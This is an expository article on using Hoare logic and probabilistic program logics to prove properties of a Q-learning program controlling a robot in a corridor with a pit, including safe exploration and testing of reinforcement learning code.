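# Hoare logic for reinforcement learning programs and its limits during exploration

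## Hoare triples, reinforcement learning and a small example

Hoare logic is a system of rules for proving that a computer program meets its specification. The British computer scientist Tony Hoare published it in 1969. A proof in Hoare logic covers every starting point that satisfies a stated condition, whereas a test checks the program's result from only one.

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. Games, robots and industrial control are typical applications.

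Hoare logic applies to programs that learn, as it does to other programs. The difficulty is that a learning robot's behavior depends on more than its code, which anyone can read. It also depends on how the robot's surroundings respond, and often nobody has fully described those responses. The robot has to act to discover them, and some actions do damage that later learning cannot repair.

### Hoare triples

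A two-line program can show the idea. The symbol := means the computer works out the expression on the right and stores the result in the variable on the left.

```
{ x ≥ 1 }
y := x + 1
z := 2 · y
{ z ≥ 4 }
```

The lines in braces are conditions on the variables, not instructions. Together with the program, they mean that if x is at least 1 when the program starts, then z is at least 4 when it ends. If x is at least 1, the first instruction makes y at least 2, and the second makes z at least 4. Starting with x = 0 gives z = 2, but this does not contradict the statement, which covers only starts where x is at least 1.

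A statement of this form is a Hoare triple, written {P} C {Q}, where C is a program, P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. The two-line program always finishes, but a program with a loop may run forever and never reach a final state to which Q could apply. A triple therefore has two possible readings. Partial correctness means that if a run of C starts in a state satisfying P and finishes, it ends in a state satisfying Q. Total correctness also requires every run that starts in a state satisfying P to finish.

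The difference appears in the first program proved correct in this logic, a routine in Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. All the variables are nonnegative integers.

```
r := x
q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y
    q := q + 1
```

At the end, q should hold the quotient and r the remainder. For x = 17 and y = 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the loop stops because 2 is less than 5. Checking every possible run this way would never end, so the proof uses the condition x = r + y · q, which stays true as r and q change. It holds before the loop starts because r equals x and q equals 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, which leaves r + y · q unchanged.

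A loop invariant is a condition that holds before a loop starts and that every pass through the loop preserves. When the division loop stops, the invariant x = r + y · q still holds and the test y ≤ r has failed, so r is smaller than y. Therefore q is the quotient and r is the remainder when x is divided by y.

This argument does not assume that y is positive. If y is 0, each pass subtracts nothing, the test 0 ≤ r stays true, and the program never ends. The triple is still true as a statement of partial correctness, since there is no finished run to contradict it. Hoare wrote that his rules gave no basis for proving that a program terminates. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, show that total correctness in this case requires a precondition that y is greater than 0 and a quantity that decreases on every pass but cannot decrease forever. The variable r meets this second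 requirement.

Apt and Olderog trace the ideas behind Hoare's notation to a talk that Alan Turing gave in Cambridge in 1949. Turing proposed that a programmer should attach to a program a number of assertions that someone else could check one by one, together with a quantity that decreases until the machine stops. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, formalized this for flowcharts. He attached a proposition to each connection in the chart and required a proof, for every command, that if the proposition on the way in is true, the one on the way out will be true as well. Hoare credited Floyd and adapted the method to ordinary program text, with an axiom for assignments and a few rules for combining instructions.

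### A robot in a corridor

The learning program used from here on controls a robot in a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The robot starts in cell 2 and has two actions, L (move one cell left) and R (move one cell right). Taking R in cell 4 leaves the robot where it is. Cell 0 is a pit, and a run ends when the robot falls in. Each step that ends in cell 1 gives a reward of 1, each step that ends in cell 4 gives 0.2, and all other steps give 0.

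The corridor has two versions. In World A, the floor of cell 1 is firm, and the robot can step back from there to cell 2. In World B, the floor of cell 1 slopes towards the pit, and either action taken there drops the robot in.

| Robot in | L leads to | R leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, World A | cell 0 (pit) | cell 2 |
| Cell 1, World B | cell 0 (pit) | cell 0 (pit) |
| Cell 2 | cell 1, pays 1 | cell 3 |
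| Cell 3 | cell 2 | cell 4, pays 0.2 |
| Cell 4 | cell 3 | cell 4, pays 0.2 |

Each version is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a task in reinforcement learning. An MDP consists of a set of states (here, the cells), a set of actions, the rewards, and the probabilities of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the corridor they are all 0 or 1, but in general the same action in the same state can lead to different next states.

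A policy is the rule by which the learner picks an action in each state. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and the usual choice is the discounted sum

r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · r₃ + …

where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. In the corridor γ is 0.9. A reward of 1 on the next step counts in full, the same reward one step later counts 0.9, and another step later 0.81. Discounting keeps the sum finite even for a run that never ends.

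By this measure, the best first move is L in World A and R in World B. In World A, the robot does best to shuttle between cells 2 and 1. This gives a reward of 1 on every other step, which from the start is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26. In World B, moving left first also gives a reward of 1, but on the next step the robot is in the pit. Going right and staying in cell 4 gives nothing on the first step and 0.2 on each step after it, for a discounted total of 1.8.

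### How the table learns

That calculation used the transitions of both worlds, which the robot does not know. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, describe a method that does without them and never builds a map of its surroundings. The learner keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The entry is an estimate of the discounted sum that the learner will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. (The name has nothing to do with the Q of a postcondition. An entry of the table always has a state and an action in parentheses.)

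After each step the learner has four pieces of information: the state s it was in, the action a it took, the reward r it received, and the state s′ in which it ended up. It then changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) := (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, b))

The maximum runs over all actions b that are possible in s′. The last part of the formula is the new evidence: the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state, taken from the current table. If the run has ended, the value of the next state is 0. The learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves towards the new evidence. In the corridor α is 0.5, so the new entry is the average of the old entry and the new evidence.

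Suppose that all entries start at 0 and that the robot goes left first. It lands in cell 1 and receives a reward of 1, so Q(2, L) rises to 0.5. Then it goes right. In World A, this returns it to cell 2 with no reward, but the largest entry for cell 2 is now 0.5, so Q(1, R) becomes 0.5 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.225. Over many steps, such updates spread the value of a reward to the cells from which the robot can reach it.

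In World B the step to the right ends in the pit. The reward is 0 and nothing more can follow, so Q(1, R) stays at 0 and the fall leaves the table unchanged. A second robot that started with this table would have 0.5 for L and 0 for R in cell 2, and it would most likely walk the same way. The designer could add a penalty for landing in the pit, but it would change the table only after a robot had fallen.

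### Why the robot has to explore

The update formula does not specify how the learner picks its actions. A greedy learner always takes the action with the largest entry. If a greedy robot breaks ties by choosing R and starts with a table full of zeros, it walks to cell 4, receives 0.2, and stays there permanently, because R in cell 4 now has a positive entry and L does not. In World A, it never learns that the reward in cell 1 is five times as large. In World B, it does as well as any robot could, but only by luck. Exploration means taking actions whose results are not yet known, in order to learn them. Without it, a learner may keep returning to the first reward it finds.

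The simplest way to add exploration is ε-greedy choice. With a small probability ε, the learner picks one of its actions uniformly at random, and otherwise takes the greedy action. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the robot takes the action with the lower entry on one step in twenty, on average.

Watkins and Dayan proved that, with suitable learning rates, the table converges to the correct values with probability 1. The most important condition in their theorem is that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and they argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less. In the corridor, this includes taking L in cell 1, which leads into the pit in both worlds. The theorem does not require each step to begin where the last one ended, so the robot can be put back in the corridor after each fall, but without such a reset learning ends at the first fall.

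With ε-greedy choice and no limit on the number of steps, the robot is certain to fall eventually. In World A the entry for L in cell 1 never rises above 0, so the robot goes left there only when it picks at random. If ε is 0.1, it has a one in twenty chance of going left on each visit and falls on its twentieth visit on average, whereas in World B it falls on its first visit.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) framed this difficulty in the way much later work does. They list safe exploration as one of five research problems. Every autonomous learner, they write, must sometimes take actions that do not look ideal on present information but help it learn about its environment. These actions are dangerous because the learner does not understand their consequences well. In a video game the worst outcome is a lower score, but elsewhere a bad action may destroy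 the learner or trap it in states it cannot leave. The problem is to keep exploration from causing harm that outweighs its long-term value. In their example, a cleaning robot should try different ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

They distinguish this problem from that of a badly chosen reward. Even if a designer specifies the right objective, the robot can be destroyed while it is learning.

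The usual exploration methods do not help here. Amodei and colleagues point out that neither ε-greedy choice nor R-max, which treats any untried action as the best possible, does anything to avoid dangerous situations. In the corridor, R-max would send the robot to cell 1 precisely because the robot has never acted there. Amodei and colleagues also suspect that a coherent exploration plan, kept up over many steps, could do more harm than random moves.

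Engineers often deal with the danger by writing safety rules by hand. A learning helicopter, for instance, can have a fixed collision-avoidance routine that takes over whenever it flies too near the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. The corridor shows why the second condition matters. A designer who has World A in mind forbids L in cell 1, and in that world the robot never falls. In World B the same ban blocks only one of two fatal actions, so the designer has to forbid L one cell earlier, in cell 2. But if the robot is in World A, that earlier ban makes it lose about two thirds of the reward it could have earned. The same choice arises with shields, which are filters that compute such bans from a model of the environment.

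### The learning program

Here is the whole program. The number N is the largest number of steps in a run.

```
 1  Q(x, a) := 0 for every cell x and action a
 2  s := 2;  n := 0
 3  while s ≠ 0 and n < N do
 4      with probability ε:  a := L or R, with equal chances
 5      otherwise:  a := R if Q(s, R) ≥ Q(s, L), else L
 6      (s′, r) := env(s, a)
 7      if s′ = 0 then m := 0 else m := max(Q(s′, L), Q(s′, R))
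 8      Q(s, a) := 0.5 · Q(s, a) + 0.5 · (r + 0.9 · m)
 9      s := s′;  n := n + 1
10  end
```

Lines 4 and 5 make the ε-greedy choice, and lines 7 and 8 perform the Q-learning update. Only line 6 interacts with the corridor. It sends the current cell and the chosen action, and receives a new cell and a reward. The function env does not appear in the program, because it stands for the floor, the wheels and gravity. Worlds A and B have different versions of env but run the same ten lines. The two versions agree on seven of the eight combinations of an action and a cell outside the pit, and differ only on action R in cell 1.

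Hoare began his 1969 paper by claiming that all the consequences of running a program in a given environment can in principle be found "from the text of the program itself". The environments in that paper are computers, and even there he found that the text does not settle everything. For example, computers differ in what they do when a sum exceeds the largest number they can store. On a toy machine whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the sum 3 + 1 may have no result, stay at 3, or wrap round to 0.

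Hoare dealt with this by dividing the axioms of arithmetic into two groups. Nine of them hold on all three kinds of machine, so a proof that uses only these nine is valid on all three. A proof that depends on how a machine handles overflow must include that behavior as a precondition, and it is valid only on machines that satisfy the precondition.

The same division is possible for line 6. Some facts about env hold in both worlds, such as that no reward is larger than 1, but the result of R in cell 1 differs between them. One practical difference is that a programmer can look up how a computer handles overflow, or test it without risk, while the robot's designer may have to send the robot into cell 1 to learn what the floor is like. Which statements about this program can one prove without knowing which world it runs in?

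## Proving a learning loop correct

A proof in Hoare logic follows the text of the program. Each kind of instruction has its own rule, and one further rule adjusts the conditions so that the proofs of separate instructions can be combined. The table lists the rules, which Apt and Olderog give in the same form. The notation P[x := t] means the condition P with x replaced by the expression t.

| Rule | If one has shown | one may conclude | In words |
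|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | (nothing) | {P[x := t]} x := t {P} | For P to hold of x afterwards, it must hold of t beforehand. |
| Sequence | {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} | {P} C₁; C₂ {Q} | The condition after one instruction serves as the condition before the next. |
| Condition | {P and B} C₁ {Q} and {P and not B} C₂ {Q} | {P} if B then C₁ else C₂ {Q} | Both branches must lead to Q. |
| Loop | {P and B} C {P} | {P} while B do C {P and not B} | What every pass preserves still holds when the loop stops, and the test has then failed. |
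| Consequence | P implies P′, {P′} C {Q′}, Q′ implies Q | {P} C {Q} | One may assume more at the start and promise less at the end. |

The assignment rule works backwards. In the two-line program y := x + 1; z := 2 · y, the goal was z ≥ 4. Replacing z with 2 · y gives 2 · y ≥ 4, or y ≥ 2. Replacing y with x + 1 gives x + 1 ≥ 2, or x ≥ 1, which is the triple's precondition.

This calculation finds the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees a given postcondition. The condition x ≥ 7 would also guarantee z ≥ 4, but it excludes smaller values of x that also work. Edsger Dijkstra introduced the concept in 1975, and his definition also requires the program to finish. Kfoury (2018), in *Hoare Logic and Variations*, notes that a triple is most informative when its precondition is as weak as possible and its postcondition as strong as possible.

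Loops are harder to prove correct than other statements because Dijkstra's weakest precondition for a loop is an infinite series of conditions, one for each possible number of passes. In practice, someone has to find an invariant instead.

Stephen Cook proved in 1978 that the rules are enough to prove every true statement of partial correctness about programs built from these instructions. This holds provided that proofs may use any true fact of arithmetic and that the language of conditions can describe the program's intermediate states. Logicians call this property relative completeness.

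### An environment that may do anything

The rules cover every line of the learning program except line 6, (s′, r) := env(s, a), because nobody has the text of env. One way round this is to assume almost nothing about it. Apt and Olderog describe an instruction, written x := ?, that gives x an arbitrary value. Any condition that does not mention x is still true afterwards. For the corridor, line 6 becomes

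(s′, r) := any cell, and any number from 0 to 1

To guarantee that a condition holds after this instruction, we have to prove it for every cell s′ and every reward r between 0 and 1. Worlds A and B both produce only such cells and rewards, but so do some environments that are not Markov decision processes, such as a corridor whose floor gives way on the tenth visit.

The proof can treat the choice of action in lines 4 and 5 the same way. It ignores the probability ε and requires the condition to hold whether the program picks L or R, so it covers every value of ε and every other way of choosing between the two actions.

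### Why the table stays between 0 and 10

With so few assumptions, one can still prove that every entry of the table stays between 0 and 10. This is the loop invariant:

0 ≤ Q(x, b) ≤ 10 for every cell x and action b

The invariant holds before the loop starts, because line 1 sets every entry to 0 and line 2 does not change the table. To show that each pass preserves it, we work backwards from the end of the pass, as we did for the two-line program.

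Line 9 changes only s and n, and neither appears in the invariant, so the invariant must hold before line 9. Line 8 changes only Q(s, a), so before line 8 every other entry must lie between 0 and 10, as must the value that line 8 will assign to Q(s, a).

Plain substitution can go wrong with tables. Apt and Olderog give an example with a table t that holds 2 in both place 1 and place 2. After the instruction t[t[2]] := 1, the value of t[t[2]] is 2 rather than 1, because the instruction has changed t[2] to 1 and t[t[2]] now means t[1]. A safe method is to treat the whole table as one variable, whose new value is a table that differs from the old one in a single place. Line 8 is then harmless, since its indices s and a are ordinary variables that do not depend on the table.

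Line 7 sets m either to 0 or to the larger of two entries. If the invariant holds at the start of the pass, m lies between 0 and 10 in both cases, whatever cell s′ is. The reward r lies between 0 and 1 by assumption. This gives

0 ≤ r + 0.9 · m ≤ 1 + 9 = 10

0 ≤ 0.5 · Q(s, a) + 0.5 · (r + 0.9 · m) ≤ 5 + 5 = 10

The new entry is the average of two numbers between 0 and 10, so it lies in the same range. Therefore, if the invariant holds at the start of a pass, it also holds at the end. By the loop rule, it still holds when the loop stops.

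The bound of 10 is the solution of b = 1 + 0.9 · b. A bound of 9 would not be an invariant, since 1 + 0.9 · 9 = 9.1. In World A, no correct entry is larger than about 5.26, but the proof also covers a corridor that gives a reward of 1 on every step, where entries can get arbitrarily close to 10.

The robot's first step to the left is one such update, and it raises Q(2, L) from 0 to 0.5 in both worlds. In World B, the robot falls into the pit on its next step. The run ends with Q(2, L) at 0.5 and every other entry at 0, all within the bounds. The proof covers this run, as it covers every run in any environment with rewards between 0 and 1, so it gives no information about where the robot goes.

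The proof's one assumption about the environment, that rewards stay between 0 and 1, is also unusually easy to guarantee. Adding the line r := max(0, min(1, r)) after line 6 enforces it, whereas no added code could make the floor of cell 1 firm. If the designer wants a penalty of 1 for falling, rewards range from −1 to 1, and the same argument keeps the table's values between −10 and 10.

### Runs without an end and runs that end well

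A successful proof of a postcondition about the robot's position, such as "the robot is not in the pit", can mean very little, although attempting one is the obvious next step.

A loop that never ends, like the division program with y = 0, satisfies any postcondition under partial correctness. The course text *Hoare Logic, Part I* gives the extreme example of a loop that does nothing forever and so satisfies even the postcondition "false".

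The learning program ends as long as every call to env returns, because N − n decreases by 1 on each pass and the loop stops when this difference reaches 0. But a designer may want a robot that works indefinitely. Suppose line 3 reads only "while s ≠ 0" and ε is 0. In both worlds, the robot walks right to cell 4 and stays there. The condition "s is not 0" is then an invariant, while the loop rule adds that s is 0 at the end. This contradiction lets one derive any postcondition, including "every entry of the table is 7". Total correctness would exclude such proofs, but it would also reject the robot's program, which is meant to keep running.

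The other reason is that a postcondition describes only the last state. This matters whenever training continues after a fall, as it usually does in a simulator. The following version puts the robot back in cell 2 each time:

```
 3  while n < N do
        (lines 4 to 8 as before)
 9      if s′ = 0 then s := 2 else s := s′
        n := n + 1
10  end
```

Here "s is not 0" is an invariant in every environment. It holds at the start, where s is 2, and line 9 preserves it for any s′. So we can prove that the robot is not in the pit when training ends, even if it fell in a hundred times during the run.

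The robot can fall many times. Suppose ε is 0.1 and, in World B, a random choice sends the robot left on its first step. It falls, and the table now has 0.5 for L in cell 2 and 0 for R. After the reset, the greedy choice is L, so the robot falls again and the entry rises to 0.75. This continues until a random choice sends the robot right, which happens on one visit in twenty. On average, the robot falls 19 more times before it first goes right.

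Although training in World B is unsafe, with enough exploration it produces a safe policy. Both entries for cell 1 stay at 0, so Q(2, L) approaches 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 1, while Q(2, R) approaches 1.8, the discounted total for going right and staying in cell 4. The table therefore comes to favor R, and a robot that follows it without further random moves never falls.

### A flag for the whole run

Both problems disappear if the conditions can refer to the whole run. *A Hoare logic for the coinductive trace-based big-step semantics of While* (2014) uses conditions on traces, the sequences of states a program passes through. Its logic covers runs that never end and extends the ordinary logics of partial and total correctness.

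A simpler repair needs only the five rules. The programmer adds a variable that records whether anything has gone wrong, sets it to true before the loop, and inserts one line directly after line 6:

```
    if s′ = 0 then safe := false
```

No instruction sets the flag back to true, so if it is true after some pass, the robot has not fallen in that pass or any earlier one. This is stronger than the invariant "s is not 0". As *Hoare Logic, Part I* explains, an invariant may fail in the middle of a pass as long as it holds again at the end. With resets, the robot falls in the middle of a pass, so the invariant can hold at the end despite the fall, but the flag stays false.

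For a robot that runs forever, the designer should ask for a proof that "safe is true" is an invariant, not only a postcondition. If it holds before the first pass and every pass preserves it, it holds after any number of passes, whether or not the loop stops.

The range of the rewards was enough to prove the bound on the table, but it is not enough to prove that the flag stays true. For the flag to be true after the new line, it must be true before that line and s′ must not be 0, the pit. Before line 6, this means that the flag must be true and no possible result of env(s, a) can be the pit. If env may return any cell, no starting state meets this condition, so the weakest precondition is "false". No other choice of invariant will help, because the robot does fall in some of the permitted environments.

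The proof therefore has to use facts about the corridor, and which facts it needs depends on what the program allows the robot to do. The program as it stands may take either action in cell 1. Its proof needs L in cell 1 to be harmless, which is false in both worlds. If the program never takes L in cell 1, the proof needs the following fact:

env(1, R) does not lead to cell 0

This is true in World A and false in World B. If the program never takes L in cell 2 either, the robot never reaches cell 1, and the proof needs only facts about cells 2, 3 and 4, which are the same in both worlds. All of these facts are about the floor and the wheels, so reading the learning program more carefully cannot establish any of them.

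### Testing real learning code

Even if the facts about the environment are right, the program may contain ordinary mistakes, many of which would not violate the bound on the table. For example, if line 7 took the smaller of the two entries instead of the larger, every entry would still stay between 0 and 10.

A misplaced reset is a more dangerous example. If a programmer moves the reset ahead of line 7, s′ is already 2 when the program computes m. The learner then treats a fall as a harmless step from cell 1 back to cell 2, so going left in World B appears to be worth about 5.26, as it is in World A. The robot learns to go left every time and falls on every second step. The postcondition that the robot is not in the pit still holds, and so does the bound, because its proof allows any s′.

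Catching such a mistake requires a precise definition of what the update should compute. *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning* (Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2023) provides one for a family of methods that includes Q-learning. The definitions it starts from end the sum of rewards at the final step of a training run, which excludes the misplaced reset. In a doctoral thesis that includes this work, *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Ghaffari explains that it is needed because researchers usually have to write their own algorithms and applications, which creates a significant risk of error, and they have no systematic method for doing so.

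A wrong update is hard to notice because, as Varshosaz and colleagues point out, the program produces a wrong number instead of crashing. The mistake may show only much later, as slow or unstable learning, and learning can be slow for many other reasons.

Their specification is a program that can carry out an update, so they compare its results with those of the code under test. They considered using it for proofs, but chose property-based testing because proofs quickly get tied to the details of each algorithm. In property-based testing, the programmer writes a general property and a tool checks it on hundreds of generated inputs. One property they test is that no table entry grows too large for the computer to store. In the corridor, the bound of 10 guarantees this for all inputs.

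The faults they met in their own work were mostly elsewhere. One of their examples is a car that has to learn to brake before it reaches an obstacle. Their first model of the car's physics violated three simple properties:

- The car's position never becomes negative.
- Braking does not move a car that is standing still.
- Braking does not make a car that is moving forward go backward.

Such an error is easy to make. A common formula for the position after a time step d is p + v · d + a · d² / 2, where p is the starting position, v the speed and a the acceleration. For a car with speed 1 that brakes at −10 over a step of length 1, the formula gives p + 1 − 5, so the car ends up 4 units behind where it started. A learner trained on this model could learn that hard braking at low speed carries it away from the obstacle.

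Varshosaz and colleagues report that simple tests of this kind remove the main bugs quickly, and that the learning algorithms cause fewer problems in practice. Many people run the same algorithms and find the mistakes in them, but each new task needs a new description of its states, transitions and rewards. For the corridor, this description would be a simulated version of env. The proof about the table does not check this simulation, because the proof holds for any env with rewards in the right range.

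They used mutation testing to measure how well their tests catch errors. A tool creates altered versions of a working program, called mutants, by making small changes such as replacing "true" with "false", and counts how many fail at least one test. Over eight learning problems, the tests caught 167 of 194 valid mutants. For six of the problems, the tests caught at least 90%. The lowest score, 73%, was for the largest problem, a controller for drinking-water pumps that the team developed with a public utility. Some mutants survived because the generated inputs did not include extreme values.

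Some of this protection takes the programmer almost no effort. Tests that apply to every learning problem, such as checking that each step leads to a state the learner can represent, caught more than 48% of the mutants in every problem except the pumps. The team also swapped plus and minus signs in two learning algorithms closely related to Q-learning, and the tests caught all six resulting mutants. The proof of the bound would expose a similar slip in line 8. If the line used r − 0.9 · m instead of r + 0.9 · m, an old entry of 0, a reward of 0 and an m of 10 would give a new entry of −4.5, which is outside the bound.

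These results are good evidence that tests can find errors in the code and in the simulator, but not that a simulator matches the real surroundings. The tests for the car compare the model with what its designers already know about cars. A designer who believes the floor of cell 1 is firm would write a simulator of World A and matching tests, and the simulator would pass them.

Randomness also makes testing harder. One of the tests checks that an ε-greedy learner picks an action other than the best one with the right probability, which in the corridor is one in twenty when ε is 0.1. The test can only estimate this probability from a sample, so it sometimes fails on correct code. Varshosaz and colleagues found no systematic way to set the threshold for failure. A stricter threshold catches more faults but also raises more false alarms.

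The problem is worse when a neural network replaces the table. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) examines how to define when a test has caught a mutant in this setting. Training is so random that a difference between a mutant and the original may not come from the fault. Definitions from other kinds of machine learning are also hard to reuse because they rely on accuracy, which is not the same as a learner's reward.

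The corridor proofs avoided this difficulty by treating each random choice as arbitrary. They therefore hold for every value of ε, but they cannot distinguish a robot that goes left on one step in twenty from one that always goes left.

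## Proofs about expected outcomes and convergence

An ε-greedy learner takes every action with some positive probability, so if it can reach a state where some action could make the robot fall, "the robot never falls" cannot be proved. A proof that uses true-or-false conditions can show only whether a fall is possible, but the designer needs to know how likely it is.

Hoare logic can incorporate probabilities in two ways. One keeps true-or-false conditions but lets them include probabilities, as in "the robot is in the pit with probability at most 0.05". The other replaces each condition with a number and traces it back through the program.

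### Conditions about probabilities

Rand and Zdancewic, in *VPHL* (2015), take the first way. A condition in their logic describes a distribution: the states that the program may be in at some point, with the probability of each. Hoare's rules for assignment, sequence and consequence carry over unchanged. A new rule covers the instruction y := toss(p), which makes y true with probability p and false otherwise. If Pr(b) = q holds before the toss, then afterwards

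Pr(b and y) = p · q  and  Pr(b and not y) = (1 − p) · q

The precondition may not mention y, because the toss overwrites it. For the robot in cell 1 of World A, the proof looks like this:

```
{ Pr(s = 1) = 1 }
y := toss(0.05)
{ Pr(s = 1 and y) = 0.05  and  Pr(s = 1 and not y) = 0.95 }
if y then s := 0 else s := 2
{ Pr(s = 0) = 0.05  and  Pr(s = 2) = 0.95 }
```

Loops are harder, because the classical loop rule can give false results. Rand and Zdancewic's counterexample is a loop that tosses a fair coin until it shows tails, but at most five times. The coin shows heads with probability 1/2 after every toss, which looks like an invariant, but this probability is only 1/32 when the loop ends, since all five tosses must have shown heads. The invariant fails because runs that tossed tails have already left the loop, so later tosses do not affect them.

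Their own loop rule therefore requires all runs to leave the loop after the same number of passes. The training loop that puts the robot back in cell 2 after a fall meets this requirement because it always makes exactly N passes, but the original loop does not, because it stops at the first fall. The rule also doesn't cover a loop that tosses a coin until it shows heads. That loop ends with probability 1, but the logic treats it as a program that never ends, which makes any triple about it true.

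In one of their examples, a hunter and a rabbit move among k places. At each step the hunter jumps to one of them at random, while the rabbit may follow any strategy, even one that depends on the hunter's position. The invariant is that after i steps the rabbit is still free with probability ((k − 1)/k)^i. With 20 places this is 0.95^i, which is also the probability that the robot in World A is still safe after i visits to cell 1.

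Rand and Zdancewic checked their rules in the proof assistant Coq, which verifies every step of a formal proof, but they did not show that the rules suffice to prove every true triple. Ramshaw's logic of 1979, the first of this kind, could not prove some simple true statements. Sun, Su and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relative Completeness of Satisfaction-based Probabilistic Hoare Logic With While Loop*, removed this limitation with a logic that has the same relative completeness that Cook had proved for ordinary Hoare logic. In their logic, the probabilities of the final states may add up to less than 1, with the remainder being the chance that the program never ends, so runs may leave a loop at different times.

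### Weakest preexpectations

The second way starts from a quantity X that assigns a number from 0 to infinity to every final state. The weakest preexpectation of a program C, written pre(C, X), is the expected value of X after C has run, as a function of the starting state. A condition can be represented by an X that is 1 where the condition is true and 0 where it is false. For example, if X is 1 in the pit and 0 elsewhere, pre(C, X) is the probability that the robot ends in the pit.

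As Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024), in *J-P*, recount, Dexter Kozen was the first to propose a logic for the expected values of programs with unbounded loops. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan then added arbitrary choices and coined the name, after Dijkstra's weakest preconditions. Batz and colleagues give these rules, with a further instruction for collecting a reward:

| Program | Its preexpectation for X |
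|---|---|
| x := t | X with x replaced by t |
| C₁; C₂ | pre(C₁, pre(C₂, X)) |
| C₁ with probability p, otherwise C₂ | p · pre(C₁, X) + (1 − p) · pre(C₂, X) |
| C₁ or C₂, chosen arbitrarily | the smaller (or the larger) of pre(C₁, X) and pre(C₂, X) |
| reward r | r + X |
| if B then C₁ else C₂ | pre(C₁, X) where B is true, pre(C₂, X) where it is false |
| while B do C | the smallest Y that equals pre(C, Y) where B is true and X where it is false |

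The assignment rule is the same as Hoare's, except that it applies to a number instead of a condition. The rule for random choice takes an average weighted by probability. In cell 1 of World A, the robot moves to cell 0 with probability 0.05 and otherwise to cell 2. If X is 1 in the pit and 0 elsewhere, the rule gives 0.05 · 1 + 0.95 · 0 = 0.05.

If the proof treats the same choice as arbitrary, the minimum chance of a fall is 0 and the maximum is 1, which is all that the earlier corridor proofs could establish. The designer should use the maximum if an adversary controls the choice or if nobody knows how it will turn out. If the robot's own controller makes the choice, the minimum is the best that a well-designed controller can achieve.

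The reward instruction can also represent quantities other than the learner's own reward. A designer can put "reward 1" after every fall, set X to 0, and obtain the expected number of falls in a training run. Over 14 visits to cell 1 in World A, with a reset after each fall, that number is 14 · 0.05 = 0.7.

### The matching decision process

Every program in this language describes a Markov decision process. Each state consists of the current values of the variables and the instructions still to run, and the actions are the arbitrary choices. The learning program's process has far more states than the corridor because its variables include the whole table.

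In the main theorem about the rules, Batz and colleagues prove that, for every program and every X, the version that takes the smaller value computes the minimal expected reward in this process, and the version that takes the larger value computes the maximal one. The reward of a run is the sum of what it collects along the way, plus the value of X in its final state. A run that never ends gets nothing from X. The minimum and maximum are taken over all ways of making the arbitrary choices, including those that depend on the whole history of the run.

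The theorem shows that a decision process and the preexpectation rules give the same number, even though the process runs forward under a policy fixed from the start, while the rules work backward through the program text and settle each choice when they reach it. A designer can therefore calculate from the text and rely on the result as a fact about the program's runs.

Batz and colleagues could not take this theorem directly from the standard textbook on decision processes, which assumes that rewards and expected totals are finite. Checking that assumption for a program would require another way to compute expected values, which the rules are meant to provide. The assumption also fails for quite simple programs. A random walk that steps left or right with equal probability reaches any given neighbor of its starting point with probability 1, but the expected number of steps is infinite.

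The total reward in the theorem has no discount. To model the corridor's discount of 0.9, the designer can let the run stop with probability 0.1 after every step. The second reward then counts with probability 0.9, the third with probability 0.81, and so on.

### A rule for upper bounds

The rule for loops in the table defines the right number but gives no practical way to find it. As with invariants, someone has to propose a candidate. Let I be a quantity that meets two conditions:

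- Where B is false, I is at least X.
- Where B is true, I is at least pre(C, I).

If one pass through the loop does not raise the expected value of a bound *I*, then *I* is at least the preexpectation of the whole loop in every starting state.

The proof, known as Park induction, starts with the estimate 0 in every state and applies the loop's equation repeatedly. The estimates never decrease, and their limit is the loop's preexpectation. The first estimate, 0, is at most I. If an estimate is at most I, the next one is at most the result of applying the equation to I, which is at most I by the two conditions. So every estimate is at most I, and so is the limit.

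The robot's risk in World A is a good test. With ε = 0.1, the robot prefers R in cell 1, but it still picks L there with probability 0.05. It cannot fall anywhere else, so the program needs to keep track only of k, the number of visits to cell 1 still to come:

```
while s ≠ 0 and k > 0 do
    k := k − 1
    with probability 0.05:  s := 0
```

X is 1 if the robot is in the pit and 0 otherwise. The proposed bound I is 1 if the robot is in the pit and 1 − 0.95^k if it is not. When the loop stops, either the robot is in the pit and both I and X are 1, or k is 0 and both are 0, so the first condition holds. For the second, the calculation runs backward through one pass. The random choice gives 0.05 · 1 + 0.95 · (1 − 0.95^k), and the assignment then replaces k with k − 1:

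0.05 + 0.95 · (1 − 0.95^(k−1)) = 1 − 0.95^k

This equals I, so the bound holds. The bound is also the exact probability here, because each pass leaves the expected value of I unchanged and the loop is certain to stop.

After 14 visits, the probability that the robot has fallen is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. After 100 visits it is over 99%, and it approaches 100% as the number of visits grows.

An inexact bound can still be useful. The quantity 0.05 · k also passes the test, and for 14 visits it gives 70%, a true but weaker bound that a designer can solve for ε. The chance of a fall over 1,000 visits in World A stays below 1% if 1,000 · ε/2 is less than 0.01, that is, if ε is less than 0.00002, but a robot with such a small ε hardly explores at all.

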